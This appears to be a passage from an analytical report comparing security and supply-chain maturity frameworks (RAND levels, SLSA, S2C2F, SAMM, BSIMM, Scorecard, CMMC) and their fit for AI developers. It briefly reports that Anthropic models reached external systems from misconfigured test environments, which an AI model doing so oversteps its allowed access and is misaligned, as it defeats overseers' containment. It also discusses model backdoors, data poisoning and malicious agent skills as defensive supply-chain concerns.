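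*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the August report, points out that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still misses some employees and some activity on sensitive computing clusters. In the talk *Security*, a member of the SL5 Task Force could give only a personal estimate of where AI companies stand on RAND's scale, because the answer is "not publicly stated anywhere".

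### What lawmakers ask for

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to choose measures to match. It does not use numbered levels. These developers must also adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the code defines as one that goes beyond best practice, so the requirement should rise as the field improves.

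METR maintains a model framework that developers can adapt. In an early version, METR asked for security that met at least the goals of RAND's SL3. In the corresponding passage of the August 2025 version, it asks for "robust" measures without naming a level (METR, 2025). The November version draws on both the EU code and California's SB 53 (METR, 2025).

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company that promises only "appropriate" security therefore takes much less legal risk than one that promises SL4. Anthropic deals with the law in a separate compliance document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

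In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the U.S. Congress required the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The guidance must identify the vulnerabilities of advanced AI and the parts of the AI supply chain where access would help such a state catch up or let it compromise AI systems. It must also set out strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks.

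Section 6601 concerns the same kind of attacker as RAND's top two levels, but it doesn't mention levels. It also sets no deadline, places no duty on AI companies, and allows the agency to classify the result, which would prevent customers from using it to judge a supplier. Section 1513 of the same act has more force because it leads to security standards that will become contract requirements (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

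### Grading the published frameworks

Companies don't publish their security levels, so outside raters grade what they do publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each company's framework against a list of indicators, one of which covers containment, including protecting the weights from theft. For every danger threshold a company sets, such as a model being able to help make a biological weapon, the raters look for a matching numerical threshold for containment. For example, it might require that no more than one in twenty expert teams, each with $1 million, manages to copy the weights in a test.

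Anthropic scored 10% on this indicator because it gave only a vague figure for the resources it would devote to containment. The criticism is fair, since nobody can check whether a company has met a target it never stated. But the score applies only to the written framework, so a company could set precise targets, never meet them, and still score higher than a company with excellent defences and a vague framework.

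Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold details, because a full description of their defences would help attackers. Anthropic removes these details from its public roadmap and shares the complete version with its staff and board. A low score may therefore mean only that a safeguard is unpublished, as in Huang and colleagues' scoring of open-source projects. An independent assessor could inspect the defences in confidence and publish only the level and the attacker it refers to. Customers would learn much more from that than from a grade for the framework.

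### Would either scale have caught the misconfigured tests?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached external computer systems from misconfigured test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. It says Anthropic's internal security was not a factor in the cases disclosed in July, because the test environment belonged to an outside evaluator.

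An assessor using RAND's scale would probably have missed the problem. The scale grades defences against people who want to steal weights, but in this case the model reached outside its test environment and nobody needed to steal anything. Some of RAND's measures would still have helped. RAND lists incorrect configuration among its 38 attacks and recommends two independent layers of security from SL3 upwards, while Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one, the environment's settings. An assessor who applied SL3 to the test environments would have noticed the missing layer, but a scale for weight theft gives assessors little reason to examine those environments.

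A process maturity model had a better chance of catching the failure, because it was an ordinary one. The safeguards depended on a setting, and no routine check caught the mistake. AISMM, for example, has categories for assessing providers and for monitoring what AI agents do. But an assessor can only examine the environments that somebody has listed. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria for when each team could return to its old job, yet it still overlooked outside evaluations. An assessor who started from the company's own list of systems could easily have overlooked them too.

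Reading a sample of test records would not have been enough either. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks what the review of 141,006 test runs by Anthropic covered, and whether the three incidents Anthropic found are the only ones. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

A better indicator would be the share of test runs where someone first tried to reach the internet from inside the environment and failed. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to verify their settings before every evaluation, so the data should exist. The total number of runs would have to include every run at an outside evaluator, because Anthropic's earlier security work missed those.

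## How do other supply chain frameworks set their levels?

Most known attacks on AI supply chains came through ordinary software, such as a Python package, a build process or an unpatched server. Frameworks for protecting that software existed years before SCAMM and AISMM, and AI companies can use them today. Six of the established frameworks grade very different things, from a single file to a whole company.

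### SLSA: how somebody made a file

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") grades individual artefacts. Version 1.2 of SLSA has two tracks with separate levels. The build track is about how a platform turned source code into the file that customers receive:

- **Build Level 1:** The file comes with a provenance record of who built it, by what process and from what. The record can be unsigned and incomplete, and anyone could forge it. It mainly catches honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code.
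- **Build Level 2:** A hosted build platform generates the record and signs it. Customers can then detect changes that somebody made to the file after the build.
- **Build Level 3:** The platform also stops separate builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in whether a build script could reach the signing key. Suppose an attacker gets a malicious line into the script. At Level 2 that line might be able to copy the key, and the attacker could then sign a false record for any file. At Level 3 the line cannot reach the key, but it still runs, and the platform signs an accurate record of a build that contained it.

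The source track deals with how such a line gets into the code:

- **Source Level 1:** The organisation keeps its code in a version control system.
- **Source Level 2:** The system keeps a permanent history and issues a tamper-resistant record of each change when it happens, including who made it.
- **Source Level 3:** The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical controls, such as a rule that code must pass its tests before anyone can add it.
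- **Source Level 4:** Two trusted people review every change.

At Source Level 3, the organisation chooses its own controls, so a customer has to read what they are. If someone switches a control off, the organisation has to restart its record for that control from a later revision. Few other requirements in these frameworks let a machine check that a practice has continued without a break.

A build level depends on two checks. First, the build platform's owner or an outside auditor analyses the platform. Then a customer's software trusts the platform's key up to the level the analysis supports, and automatically checks the record of each new file. A company can therefore learn a release's level in moments, faster than any interview-based assessment. But every later result depends on the first analysis and on the platform's administrators. An early draft of SLSA included rules for approving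 and logging administrators' access. The current version has no track for this, though its developers are considering one.

A valid record also helps only if the customer knows what it should contain. An attacker can build a malicious package from their own repository, on a platform that meets Build Level 3, and get an accurate Build Level 3 record. The customer's software has to check that the record names the expected repository. SLSA does not cover producers who set out to make malicious software.

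A file's level also doesn't reflect its dependencies. A program at Build Level 3 can contain two hundred libraries with no provenance. SLSA's developers deliberately chose not to use a weakest-link rule, because requiring every dependency to reach the same level first would force everyone to start at the far end of the chain, often with the components that matter least. This makes sense for tracking a producer's progress, but a customer who wants to know whether a whole product is trustworthy has to look up each part separately.

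### S2C2F: what a company lets in

The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) is for organisations that use open-source code written by others. Microsoft has used it internally since 2019 and donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), as White and Wheeler (2022), in *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F*, announced. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* divides 25 requirements among four levels:

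- **Level 1** has six basic requirements, including an inventory of open-source components, scans for known vulnerabilities and a local copy of each package.
- **Level 2** adds seven, most of which help a company to fix flaws quickly or check what it downloads. Examples are automated updates, integrity checks and an incident response plan.
- **Level 3** adds six that keep out malicious packages, such as malware scans, provenance checks and a curated feed from which developers must take their packages.
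- **Level 4** adds six for defending against the most sophisticated attackers. The company rebuilds open-source packages on machines it trusts, signs them and lists their components.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Microsoft recommends Level 3 as the goal and calls Level 4 aspirational. White and Wheeler would reserve Level 4 for the dependencies of a company's most critical projects.

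OpenSSF also matches real attacks to the level that should stop them. An integrity check at Level 2 should catch a package altered on a download mirror. Level 3 protects against dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the name of a private or separately hosted one, as in the torchtriton attack on PyTorch users. Only Level 4 deals with a compromised compiler. The levels therefore combine the CMM's list of practices with something closer to RAND's question of which attacks a defence would stop.

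The order of the requirements can cause trouble, however. Automated updates arrive at Level 2, while malware scanning and the curated feed arrive at Level 3. A Level 2 company that installed new releases immediately could have picked up the tampered LiteLLM release during the 40 minutes it was available. An integrity check would not help when the official store is distributing the tampered file. A Level 1 company that updates by hand every few weeks would probably have avoided the bad release, but it would also leave known flaws open for longer. Companies would do better to adopt a delay or a malware scan together with automated updates, even if they are not ready for the rest of Level 3.

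### SAMM and BSIMM: what firms should do and what they do

OWASP SAMM, a prescriptive model, and BSIMM, a descriptive one, both grade a company's whole software security programme.

Pravir Chandra wrote the original SAMM in 2009. According to OWASP's *The Model*, it now has five business functions and fifteen practices. Each practice has two streams of activities across three maturity levels. For each activity, the assessor records whether the company does it for none of its applications (0), some (0.25), at least half (0.5), or most or all (1). An activity scores 0 unless it meets its quality criteria. The assessor averages the two streams at each level and adds up the three levels, so a practice scores between 0 and 3.

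In SAMM, a company that does the Level 1 activities for all its applications scores 1, while one that does the activities of all three levels for only half its applications scores 1.5. The second company scores higher even though half its applications lack the basics, so a SAMM score can't be read as a level without also knowing the coverage.

BSIMM (the Building Security In Maturity Model) dates from 2008 and belongs to the software security company Black Duck. Its levels are based on how often assessors see an activity, from Level 1 for the most common to Level 3 for the rarest. An activity may be rare because it is advanced or because most firms have found it a waste of money. Companies that are assessed can compare themselves with others and see, for example, that most firms in their industry do something they do not.

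The sixteenth edition covers 111 organisations, according to TechIntelPro's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026). It found notable growth in the number of firms that produce software bills of materials, which Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) attributes to US government requirements. This illustrates the limits of a descriptive model, because the growth shows that firms responded to a rule but not that the bills of materials prevented any attacks. The organisations are also not a random sample of software companies, so "common" means common among BSIMM participants.

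This edition is the first to leave the framework's structure unchanged. Black Duck (2026) presents this as a sign that security practice has matured, but it may also be a sign of delay. Black Duck names AI as a major influence on the same firms, and a model built from observation cannot include an activity until enough firms have adopted it. SAMM's developers could add a requirement to check models for tampering without waiting for firms to adopt it, but they would be relying on judgement about whether it was worth doing.

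### NIST SP 800-161: managing suppliers

NIST's Special Publication 800-161, whose current revision came out in 2022, is a guide to managing security risks from suppliers. It applies to hardware and services as well as software, so it covers the chip makers and cloud providers that SLSA and S2C2F leave out. NIST wrote it mainly for US federal agencies, though other organisations use it too. It includes a long catalogue of controls and sorts the main practices into three groups.

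Foundational practices set the programme up. Senior managers support it, people from several departments run it, and the organisation identifies its most critical suppliers and includes security in its purchasing. Sustaining practices make the programme more effective. The organisation might check critical suppliers through site visits or third-party assessments, write security requirements into contracts and collect metrics. Enhancing practices are meant to help it predict problems. They include automation and quantitative risk analysis, such as simulations that estimate how likely a supplier is to fail and what the failure would cost.

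NIST advises organisations to standardise each group of practices before moving on to the next, for much the same reason that Paulk and colleagues warned against skipping levels in the CMM. But the publication has no thresholds or scoring rule, so an organisation that has adopted most of the foundational practices and a few sustaining ones has no official level. Nobody issues a certificate either, whereas assessors do under CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for its contractors. The groups are useful for planning what to do next, but much less useful to a customer who wants to compare two suppliers.

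### OpenSSF Scorecard: a program does the assessing

Scorecard is a free tool that scores a code repository from 0 to 10 on each of a set of checks. OpenSSF runs it every week on a million open-source projects and publishes the results. The checks include whether the project pins its dependencies, whether it has known vulnerabilities, and whether anybody has worked on it in the last 90 days.

The total is an average in which riskier checks count for more:

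$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on check $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which is 10 for critical-risk checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The tool leaves out any check it could not complete.

OpenSSF's documentation includes an example with thirteen scored checks. The repository got 8 to 10 points on six of them, including known vulnerabilities and access permissions. It got 1 for maintenance and 0 on the other six, among them the checks for a security policy and for automated code analysis. With the weights above, the total is 415 / 77.5, or about 5.4. (The documentation shows a total of 7.9, which no weights between 2.5 and 10 could produce from these scores, so it probably comes from a different run or version.)

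OpenSSF's weekly scan skips three checks because they would take too many resources to run on so many projects. Two of them scored zero in the example, so the same repository would get about 6.1 in the weekly scan. Totals also change when OpenSSF adds or refines a check, even if the project stays the same. OpenSSF warns that projects can reach the same total in many ways and that the total doesn't show which practices a project follows.

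Scorecard's checks are rules of thumb. The example repository got 10 out of 10 for code review because a setting called branch protection was on, which doesn't show that any review took place. SLSA's developers reject this kind of inference because settings are easy to get wrong and hard to keep right, so they ask for a signed record of what happened. The repository also got 0 on a check that counts how many companies its contributors come from, which would penalise a careful developer working alone. Scorecard is good for sorting through hundreds of libraries to find the few that need a closer look, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a library.

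### The frameworks side by side

"None" in the last column means the framework has no requirements specific to training data or weights, although an assessor might still ask about them.

| Framework | Unit assessed | Levels | Evidence required | Assessor | Rule for combining results | Training data and model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | One build, or one revision of source code | Build 0–3; Source 0–4 | Provenance records, signed from Build Level 2 | The customer's software; the platform's owner or an auditor for the platform | None; one level per track, and dependencies don't count | Weights can have a build level; none for data |
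| S2C2F | An organisation's use of open-source code | 1–4 | Whatever shows that it meets each requirement | The organisation | It must meet every requirement up to that level | None |
| OWASP SAMM | A software security programme | 0–3 for each of 15 practices | Answers to questions, with quality criteria | The organisation or a consultant | Averages | None (OWASP's separate AIMA covers data) |
| BSIMM | A software security programme | Three, by how common an activity is | Interviews | Outside assessors | None; comparison with other firms | Only through activities that firms already carry out |
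| NIST SP 800-161 | An organisation's management of supplier risk | Foundational, sustaining, enhancing | Not specified | Usually the organisation | None | None |
| Scorecard | A code repository | 0–10 for each check | Files, settings and history in the repository | A program | Risk-weighted average | None |
| SCAMM | An organisation's AI supply chain | 1–5 | Sixteen measured values | An internal or external assessor | Weighted average within a dimension, weakest link between dimensions | Both |
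| AISMM | A programme for securing AI | 1–5 in 12 categories | Logs, configurations, registry entries, decision documents | Usually the organisation | None; a profile | Both |

The frameworks with the strongest evidence have the narrowest scope. A machine can check a SLSA record or a repository's settings, but not whether senior managers support a programme. The two AI maturity models cover far more of what matters to an AI company, but depend much more on an assessor's judgement.

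### Four frameworks and one fine-tuned model

The company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on insurance claims could use SLSA, S2C2F, SAMM and Scorecard together with very little overlap.

Under SLSA, the company can treat fine-tuning as a build that takes a script, the base model and the claims as inputs and produces new weights. If the training job runs on a platform that meets the requirements for Build Level 3, the new model can have that level too. A customer could then check that the weights came from that platform and that script, and that nobody had replaced the file since. This check wouldn't show whether the base model contained a backdoor. SLSA treats the base model as a dependency, whose level is assessed separately.

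An S2C2F assessor would look at how the company obtains its Python libraries. At Level 3, developers would take packages from a curated feed, and a scanner would check them for malware. It is less clear what the assessor would do about the base model, because OpenSSF wrote the requirements for packages from stores such as PyPI, and models usually come from other sites. A malware scanner might find code hidden in a model file, but it would not find behaviour that an attacker had trained into the weights. S2C2F also doesn't cover the company's own code or the machines the company uses to build software and train models.

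SAMM covers some of what the other frameworks leave out. An assessor would ask whether the company considers threats when designing a product, tests its own code, tracks defects and handles incidents. The answers describe the company's habits across all its applications, so they don't show whether this month's model went through the usual process. No SAMM practice covers who may edit the insurance claims before training.

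Scorecard is most useful here for checking the projects behind the libraries. An engineer could run it on all of them in a day and find any that are no longer maintained. OpenSSF explains that one of the checks looks for executable files in a repository because reviewers can't read them. Reviewers can't read a file of weights either, but the check doesn't cover those files.

The company could do well on one of these and badly on another. If it rents a training platform that already isolates jobs and signs provenance, its models reach Build Level 3 with little effort. But if it has no list of its libraries and never scans them, it does not even reach S2C2F Level 1. A competitor might reach S2C2F Level 3 and still let an engineer fine-tune its model on a laptop and upload it by hand, which would put the model at Build Level 0.

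Which company is safer depends on the attack. A malicious package would be more likely to succeed against the first company, and an intruder with the engineer's password could more easily replace the second company's model. A customer who has seen only one of the two results would not know which problem to ask about.

### How far the frameworks reach into AI

Signing has been the easiest part to extend, because a signature works on any file. OpenSSF's model signing project released its first stable version in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the weights and their settings.

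Provenance is harder to extend. SLSA's definitions allow a record for any artefact, including a model, but SLSA traces a file back to its source, which it defines as something that people wrote or reviewed directly. Nobody wrote the weights of a base model, and no one can read a large training set in full. Two reviewers can see what a change to a line of code does before they approve it, but with a new version of a weights file they can see only that billions of numbers have changed. Source Level 4 would therefore protect the company's training script much better than the weights and data the script loads.

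The build track also has a gap here, because SLSA asks only for a best effort at listing a build's dependencies in the provenance record. A bill of materials can fill in the libraries missing from a normal program's record, but a model's record could be missing the training data. If the training script downloads a dataset partway through the job, the company could have a valid Build Level 3 record that omits the dataset. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required a complete list, and a future version may bring that back.

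Two widely used formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A company can use them to record a base model's name, version and training data, but the formats cannot make the model's developer disclose this information. S2C2F treats checking the bills of materials for open-source packages as an aspiration and puts it at Level 4. That is reasonable when a company can read the source code instead. For a downloaded model, the bill of materials may be one of the few things the company can examine, so checking it probably belongs at a lower level.

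The Coalition for Secure AI has adapted ordinary software controls to steps that exist only in AI. It recommends that developers sign each checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and verify the signature before the next stage of training, since different teams often handle each stage and store the model in between. It also treats the document search built into many AI products as part of the supply chain. An attacker who tampers with the model that indexes a company's documents could make the product retrieve the wrong ones for certain questions. The coalition also recommends recording which functions a model's program calls during training and testing, and raising an alarm if the deployed version makes unusual calls, such as one that opens a network connection. It doesn't assign levels to these controls, so a company can use them as a checklist but not to place itself on a scale.

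*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts SLSA's levels to agent skills, which are third-party extensions that let an AI agent do things like search the web or query a database. It proposes four levels of trust, from basic provenance at Level 1 to formal verification at Level 4. Such levels are needed because skills can be published without any checks, as they were on the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework that required no review or signature. The paper reports that in early 2026 the security company Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on offer there, or about 12%, and that all but six came from one campaign.

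Formal verification here means a mathematical proof that a skill cannot exceed its declared permissions. SLSA's build levels cover only how a file was made, while Bhardwaj's scale starts with a skill's origin and ends with what it can do. A skill from an unknown publisher could still have a proof of its permissions, and one from a known publisher could lack it, which is why SLSA puts unrelated threats in separate tracks. Bhardwaj also describes SLSA as having four levels, as its early drafts did, but the current build track stops at Level 3. Signed provenance is central to SLSA from Build Level 2 upwards, but Bhardwaj's tool does not yet sign anything.

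Unlike SLSA, Bhardwaj gives each skill a trust score and multiplies the scores along a chain of dependencies. If a skill depends on a second, which depends on a third, and each has a score of 0.9, the first ends up with about 0.73. Scores also decay when nobody maintains a skill. Multiplying the scores gives customers an overall result, which SLSA does not provide, but long chains get low scores even when every part is good.

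In a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious, Bhardwaj's tool raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious skills found.) These figures imply that the tool caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. This is a good result for a detector on a collection that Bhardwaj assembled, but it doesn't establish that skills at Level 3 are safer than skills at Level 2. Establishing that would require assigning levels to many skills and tracking what happened to them. The proof also doesn't rule out data theft by a skill that openly declares that it needs network access and then uses that access to steal data, because the skill has stayed within its permissions.

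### Extend the old frameworks or write new ones?

Past attacks favour extending the existing frameworks. The torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks all used ordinary software packaging, which S2C2F and SLSA already cover. A company whose engineers verify signatures on libraries can verify them on models with much the same tools. People have also had years to find mistakes in the established frameworks by using them. SLSA 1.0 dropped the fourth build level and removed source code, which version 1.2 brought back in reworked form. SCAMM has had no such revision, and its scoring table still contradicts its level definitions.

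Separate models also create problems for the companies that use them. If each model defines "provenance" a little differently, a supplier has to collect the same evidence several times, and its customers get several levels that they can't compare.

Extending a framework works only where its underlying assumption holds, and SLSA is built on the assumption that people can review the source. Poisoned data passes every check on SLSA's build track, and the track can't grade a model that a company reaches through an API because there is no file to verify. Neither S2C2F nor Scorecard would prompt an assessor to ask who can edit a training set. AISMM and SCAMM both cover data, and AISMM also covers providers and the behaviour of running AI agents. Extending a framework can also be slow. If SLSA's developers needed several versions to settle the levels for source code, which engineers have managed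 for decades, levels for training data could take longer. None of the future additions described in SLSA's current version covers data or models.

A sensible division is to use the established frameworks to grade files and the AI maturity models to grade what surrounds them. SCAMM, for example, gives build attestation a weight of 0.40 within its attestation dimension but doesn't define precisely what counts. It could instead measure the share of a company's AI models at SLSA Build Level 2 or above. The company would collect that evidence once, for SLSA, and a customer could check it without trusting the assessor. Similarly, AISMM could accept an S2C2F level as evidence for libraries in its supply chain category.

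Training data would still need its own levels. A new SLSA track would fit its developers' rule that each track should cover threats unrelated to the others, since an attacker can poison a dataset without touching the build. The first levels would be easy to write. They would require a signed manifest of the sources and a record of every change. The top level would be harder, because somebody would have to decide what can replace two-person review when a dataset is too large for anyone to read.

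## What happened when the Pentagon tied contracts to maturity levels?

The US Department of Defense writes the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into contracts, whereas a company can ignore SLSA or AISMM unless a customer asks for them. Under the programme's final rule in the Federal Register (2024), officials may not award or extend a contract that requires a CMMC level unless the company has a current passing result.

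The security requirements themselves are older than CMMC. Since 2016 the Pentagon has told contractors to protect its sensitive information with 110 specified safeguards, and for years it mostly relied on their word that they had done so. In 2019 its inspector general found that they applied the safeguards inconsistently. The Pentagon set up CMMC the next year to check, as GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the auditor that works for Congress.)

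### Three levels, set by the data

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: ordinary contract material that is not for public release | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI): material that is not secret but that the law or government policy protects, such as technical specifications | All 110 in the NIST standard SP 800-171 | The company or, if the CUI is defence-related, an accredited assessment firm, every three years |
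| 3 | CUI linked to critical programmes | The same 110, plus 24 of the 35 in SP 800-172, which are for defending against advanced attackers | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, the company must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements. The Pentagon office that needs the work chooses the level based on how sensitive the data is. A company at Level 1 may therefore have better security than one at Level 2 but handle less sensitive information.

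### How the Level 2 score works

At Level 1 a company passes only if it meets all 15 requirements. Level 2 has a score, which starts at 110 and falls with every requirement the company fails to meet, as the rule explains in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations:

$$S = 110 - \sum_{j \in U} v_j$$

Here $U$ is the set of unmet requirements and $v_j$ is the point value of requirement $j$, which is 1, 3 or 5. The possible deductions add up to 313, so scores run from −203 to 110. The minimum passing score is 88, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a presentation from the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer.

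A company that scores between 88 and 109 can pass conditionally if it has a plan for closing the remaining gaps. The plan may include only 1-point requirements, except that it may also include encryption that works but lacks government validation, which is a 3-point deduction. A few 1-point requirements that also belong to Level 1 are excluded from the plan too. Snodgrass (2025) warns contractors in *CMMC Update* that missing any excluded requirement is "an automatic fail".

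Suppose one company has no working process for handling security incidents, a 5-point requirement, and also misses ten 1-point requirements. It scores 110 − 5 − 10 = 95 and fails. A second company misses twenty 1-point requirements, all of which it is allowed to meet later. It scores 110 − 20 = 90 and passes conditionally.

The weights therefore affect the result less than they seem to. Apart from the encryption exception, a company must meet every 3-point and 5-point requirement whatever its total, so the threshold of 88 only limits how many small gaps it may have. The weights do affect the score the company reports to the Pentagon's supplier database.

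### How much maturity is left

The first version of CMMC, from 2020, was a maturity model in the older sense, with five levels. Assessors checked whether a company had security practices in place and whether it documented, managed and kept improving them. Companies complained about the complexity and the cost, and in November 2021 the Pentagon cut the scheme to three levels and stopped grading processes.

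Level 2 is now a test of compliance with a fixed list of controls. The law firm McDermott points out that these are identical to the controls in SP 800-171 except for a prefix on each number. One of them is to limit unsuccessful login attempts, and a company that switched this on last week meets it as fully as one that has enforced and tested it for ten years.

A few of the 110 requirements concern maturity because they require a company to keep checking its own safeguards, but each is still scored only as "met" or "not met".

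The list also has little to do with AI. SP 800-171 is meant to keep the government's information confidential, and none of its requirements mentions models or training data. If the company that fine-tunes models took on defence work, an assessor would ask who could read the Pentagon's documents on its servers, but would have no reason to ask whether the base model contained a backdoor.

### The suspension of 13 July

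The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have made assessments by outside firms a routine condition of contracts involving defence-related CUI. Level 3 was to follow in 2027, with the whole programme in place by 10 November 2028, according to *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, from the law firm Wiley.

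The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, less than four months before it was due to start. Program offices may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. They must also remove requirements for outside or Level 3 assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts when those next change, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Department of Defense suspends CMMC Phase II implementation* explains.

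The 110 requirements and the duty to report security incidents stayed in force. The Pentagon enforces the requirements through self-assessments and what the DoD CIO calls "select government-led assessments".

A contractor that exaggerates its score also takes a legal risk. The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue alleged breaches of cybersecurity terms in contracts. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that this risk may have grown, because self-assessment is now the main form of verification. The Australian agencies that overstated their maturity faced no comparable legal risk.

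Davies and Duffey gave three connected reasons: the cost of compliance, the shortage of assessors and the loss of small suppliers. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported that executives had warned the rule was pushing small companies out of military work and reducing competition. About three quarters of the companies in the defence industrial base are small businesses. One of the memos called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand that base quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026).

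### What does an outside assessment cost?

The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs a small contractor about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself. In *Rulemaking by Memo*, McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) conclude that about two thirds of the cost comes from the security requirements, which the suspension left in place. By these figures, the suspension saves a small contractor at most about $205,000, or 35%.

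Other estimates of the assessment's cost are much lower. In 2021 the Pentagon put it at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* estimates $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized firm. PreVeil sells CMMC compliance products, so it has an interest in making the programme look affordable, but it also counts documentation separately. The federal agency's $205,000 may include months of preparing records for an outsider to read, which would explain part of the gap. If so, a simpler assessment could save small companies a lot of money without ending outside checks.

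### Were there too few assessors?

The Pentagon said roughly 100,000 companies needed assessment and roughly 100 assessors were available, though the second figure counts firms, not people. According to GAO, there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025. Experts who spoke to Host (2026) for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* wanted thousands of assessors.

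McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that there was no shortage. Between November 2025 and June 2026, new Level 2 certifications rose from 123 a month to 279 and totalled 1,666. They estimate that the firms could have issued 2,939 in that time at half capacity. The Pentagon had expected about 500 companies to get certified in the first year.

On these numbers, assessors had time to spare before the deadline, but they might not have coped after it. By June, half capacity was a little over 400 assessments a month, so full capacity was perhaps 800. Since a certificate lasts three years, 100,000 companies would need about 2,800 assessments a month. At 800 a month, assessors could have kept about 29,000 companies certified.

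Whether that was enough depends on how many companies needed an outside assessment, and when. Not every contractor handles defence-related CUI, and companies would have come under the rule only as their contracts came up. The number of assessment firms was also growing. Neither McLaughlin and Rishikof's evidence of idle assessors nor the Pentagon's comparison of 100,000 with 100 settles the question.

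GAO had anticipated the problem in March 2026, when it reported that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. It recommended that the Pentagon make such a plan, and the Pentagon agreed. The Pentagon could already waive the requirement in individual cases, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would not solve the shortage and could defeat the programme's purpose.

### The case for the pause and the case against it

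*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies had objections besides cost. Davies said that compliance "doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes one moment while attacks are constant. Davies also complained that CMMC protects data about weapons but not the machines that make them, so a certified manufacturer could still lose its production line to an attack.

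The complaint about factories is a good reason to rewrite the list. The point about timing is a weaker reason for this pause, because a self-assessment every three years also captures only one moment, and nobody outside the company verifies it.

Many contractors welcomed the decision. Davies reported more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, over half in favour of the pause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the federal government more than $170 billion of goods and services in a year, also supports it. Contractors would have paid for the assessments, so they had a financial reason to support the pause.

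The opponents include people who would have earned money from the assessments. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and needless cost, but it told the Pentagon that a market of private assessors is the opposite of bureaucracy. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

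McLaughlin and Rishikof make the fullest case against the pause. They accept that costs fall hardest on small firms, but would rather subsidise those firms, train more assessors or divide the requirements more finely. They object mainly that the Pentagon has gone back to trusting the self-reports that led it to create CMMC. The two memos discuss burdens and red tape at length but never mention China, Russia or espionage.

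Industry assessments that found no company fully compliant have been cited as evidence that self-reporting failed, but a company that misses just one of the 110 requirements also counts as not fully compliant. The inspector general's findings from 2019 are better evidence. Outside certification has problems too. In 2025 the inspector general found that the Pentagon had not properly checked whether assessment firms were eligible before authorising them (Shaw, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*).

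The government-led assessments now determine how much verification remains. If the Pentagon chose companies at random and published how far their own scores differed from its assessors' scores, most small firms would pay nothing and the public would learn how reliable self-assessment is. The results would also help in deciding whether to bring back the outside assessments.

### Can a memo suspend a rule?

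CMMC is based on two regulations that the Pentagon adopted after inviting public comment. McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that the Pentagon generally has to use the same process to change them. They concede that it has a good defence on timing, because the regulations already provide for phases and an agency can usually adjust its own schedule. Removing requirements from contracts that already contain them is harder to describe as a delay.

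They consider the memo's ban on all waivers during the review its clearest flaw, though a smaller point, because the regulations let senior officials waive CMMC requirements case by case. The Pentagon also has to explain a change in policy and consider those who relied on the old one, such as companies that had already spent money to be ready by November.

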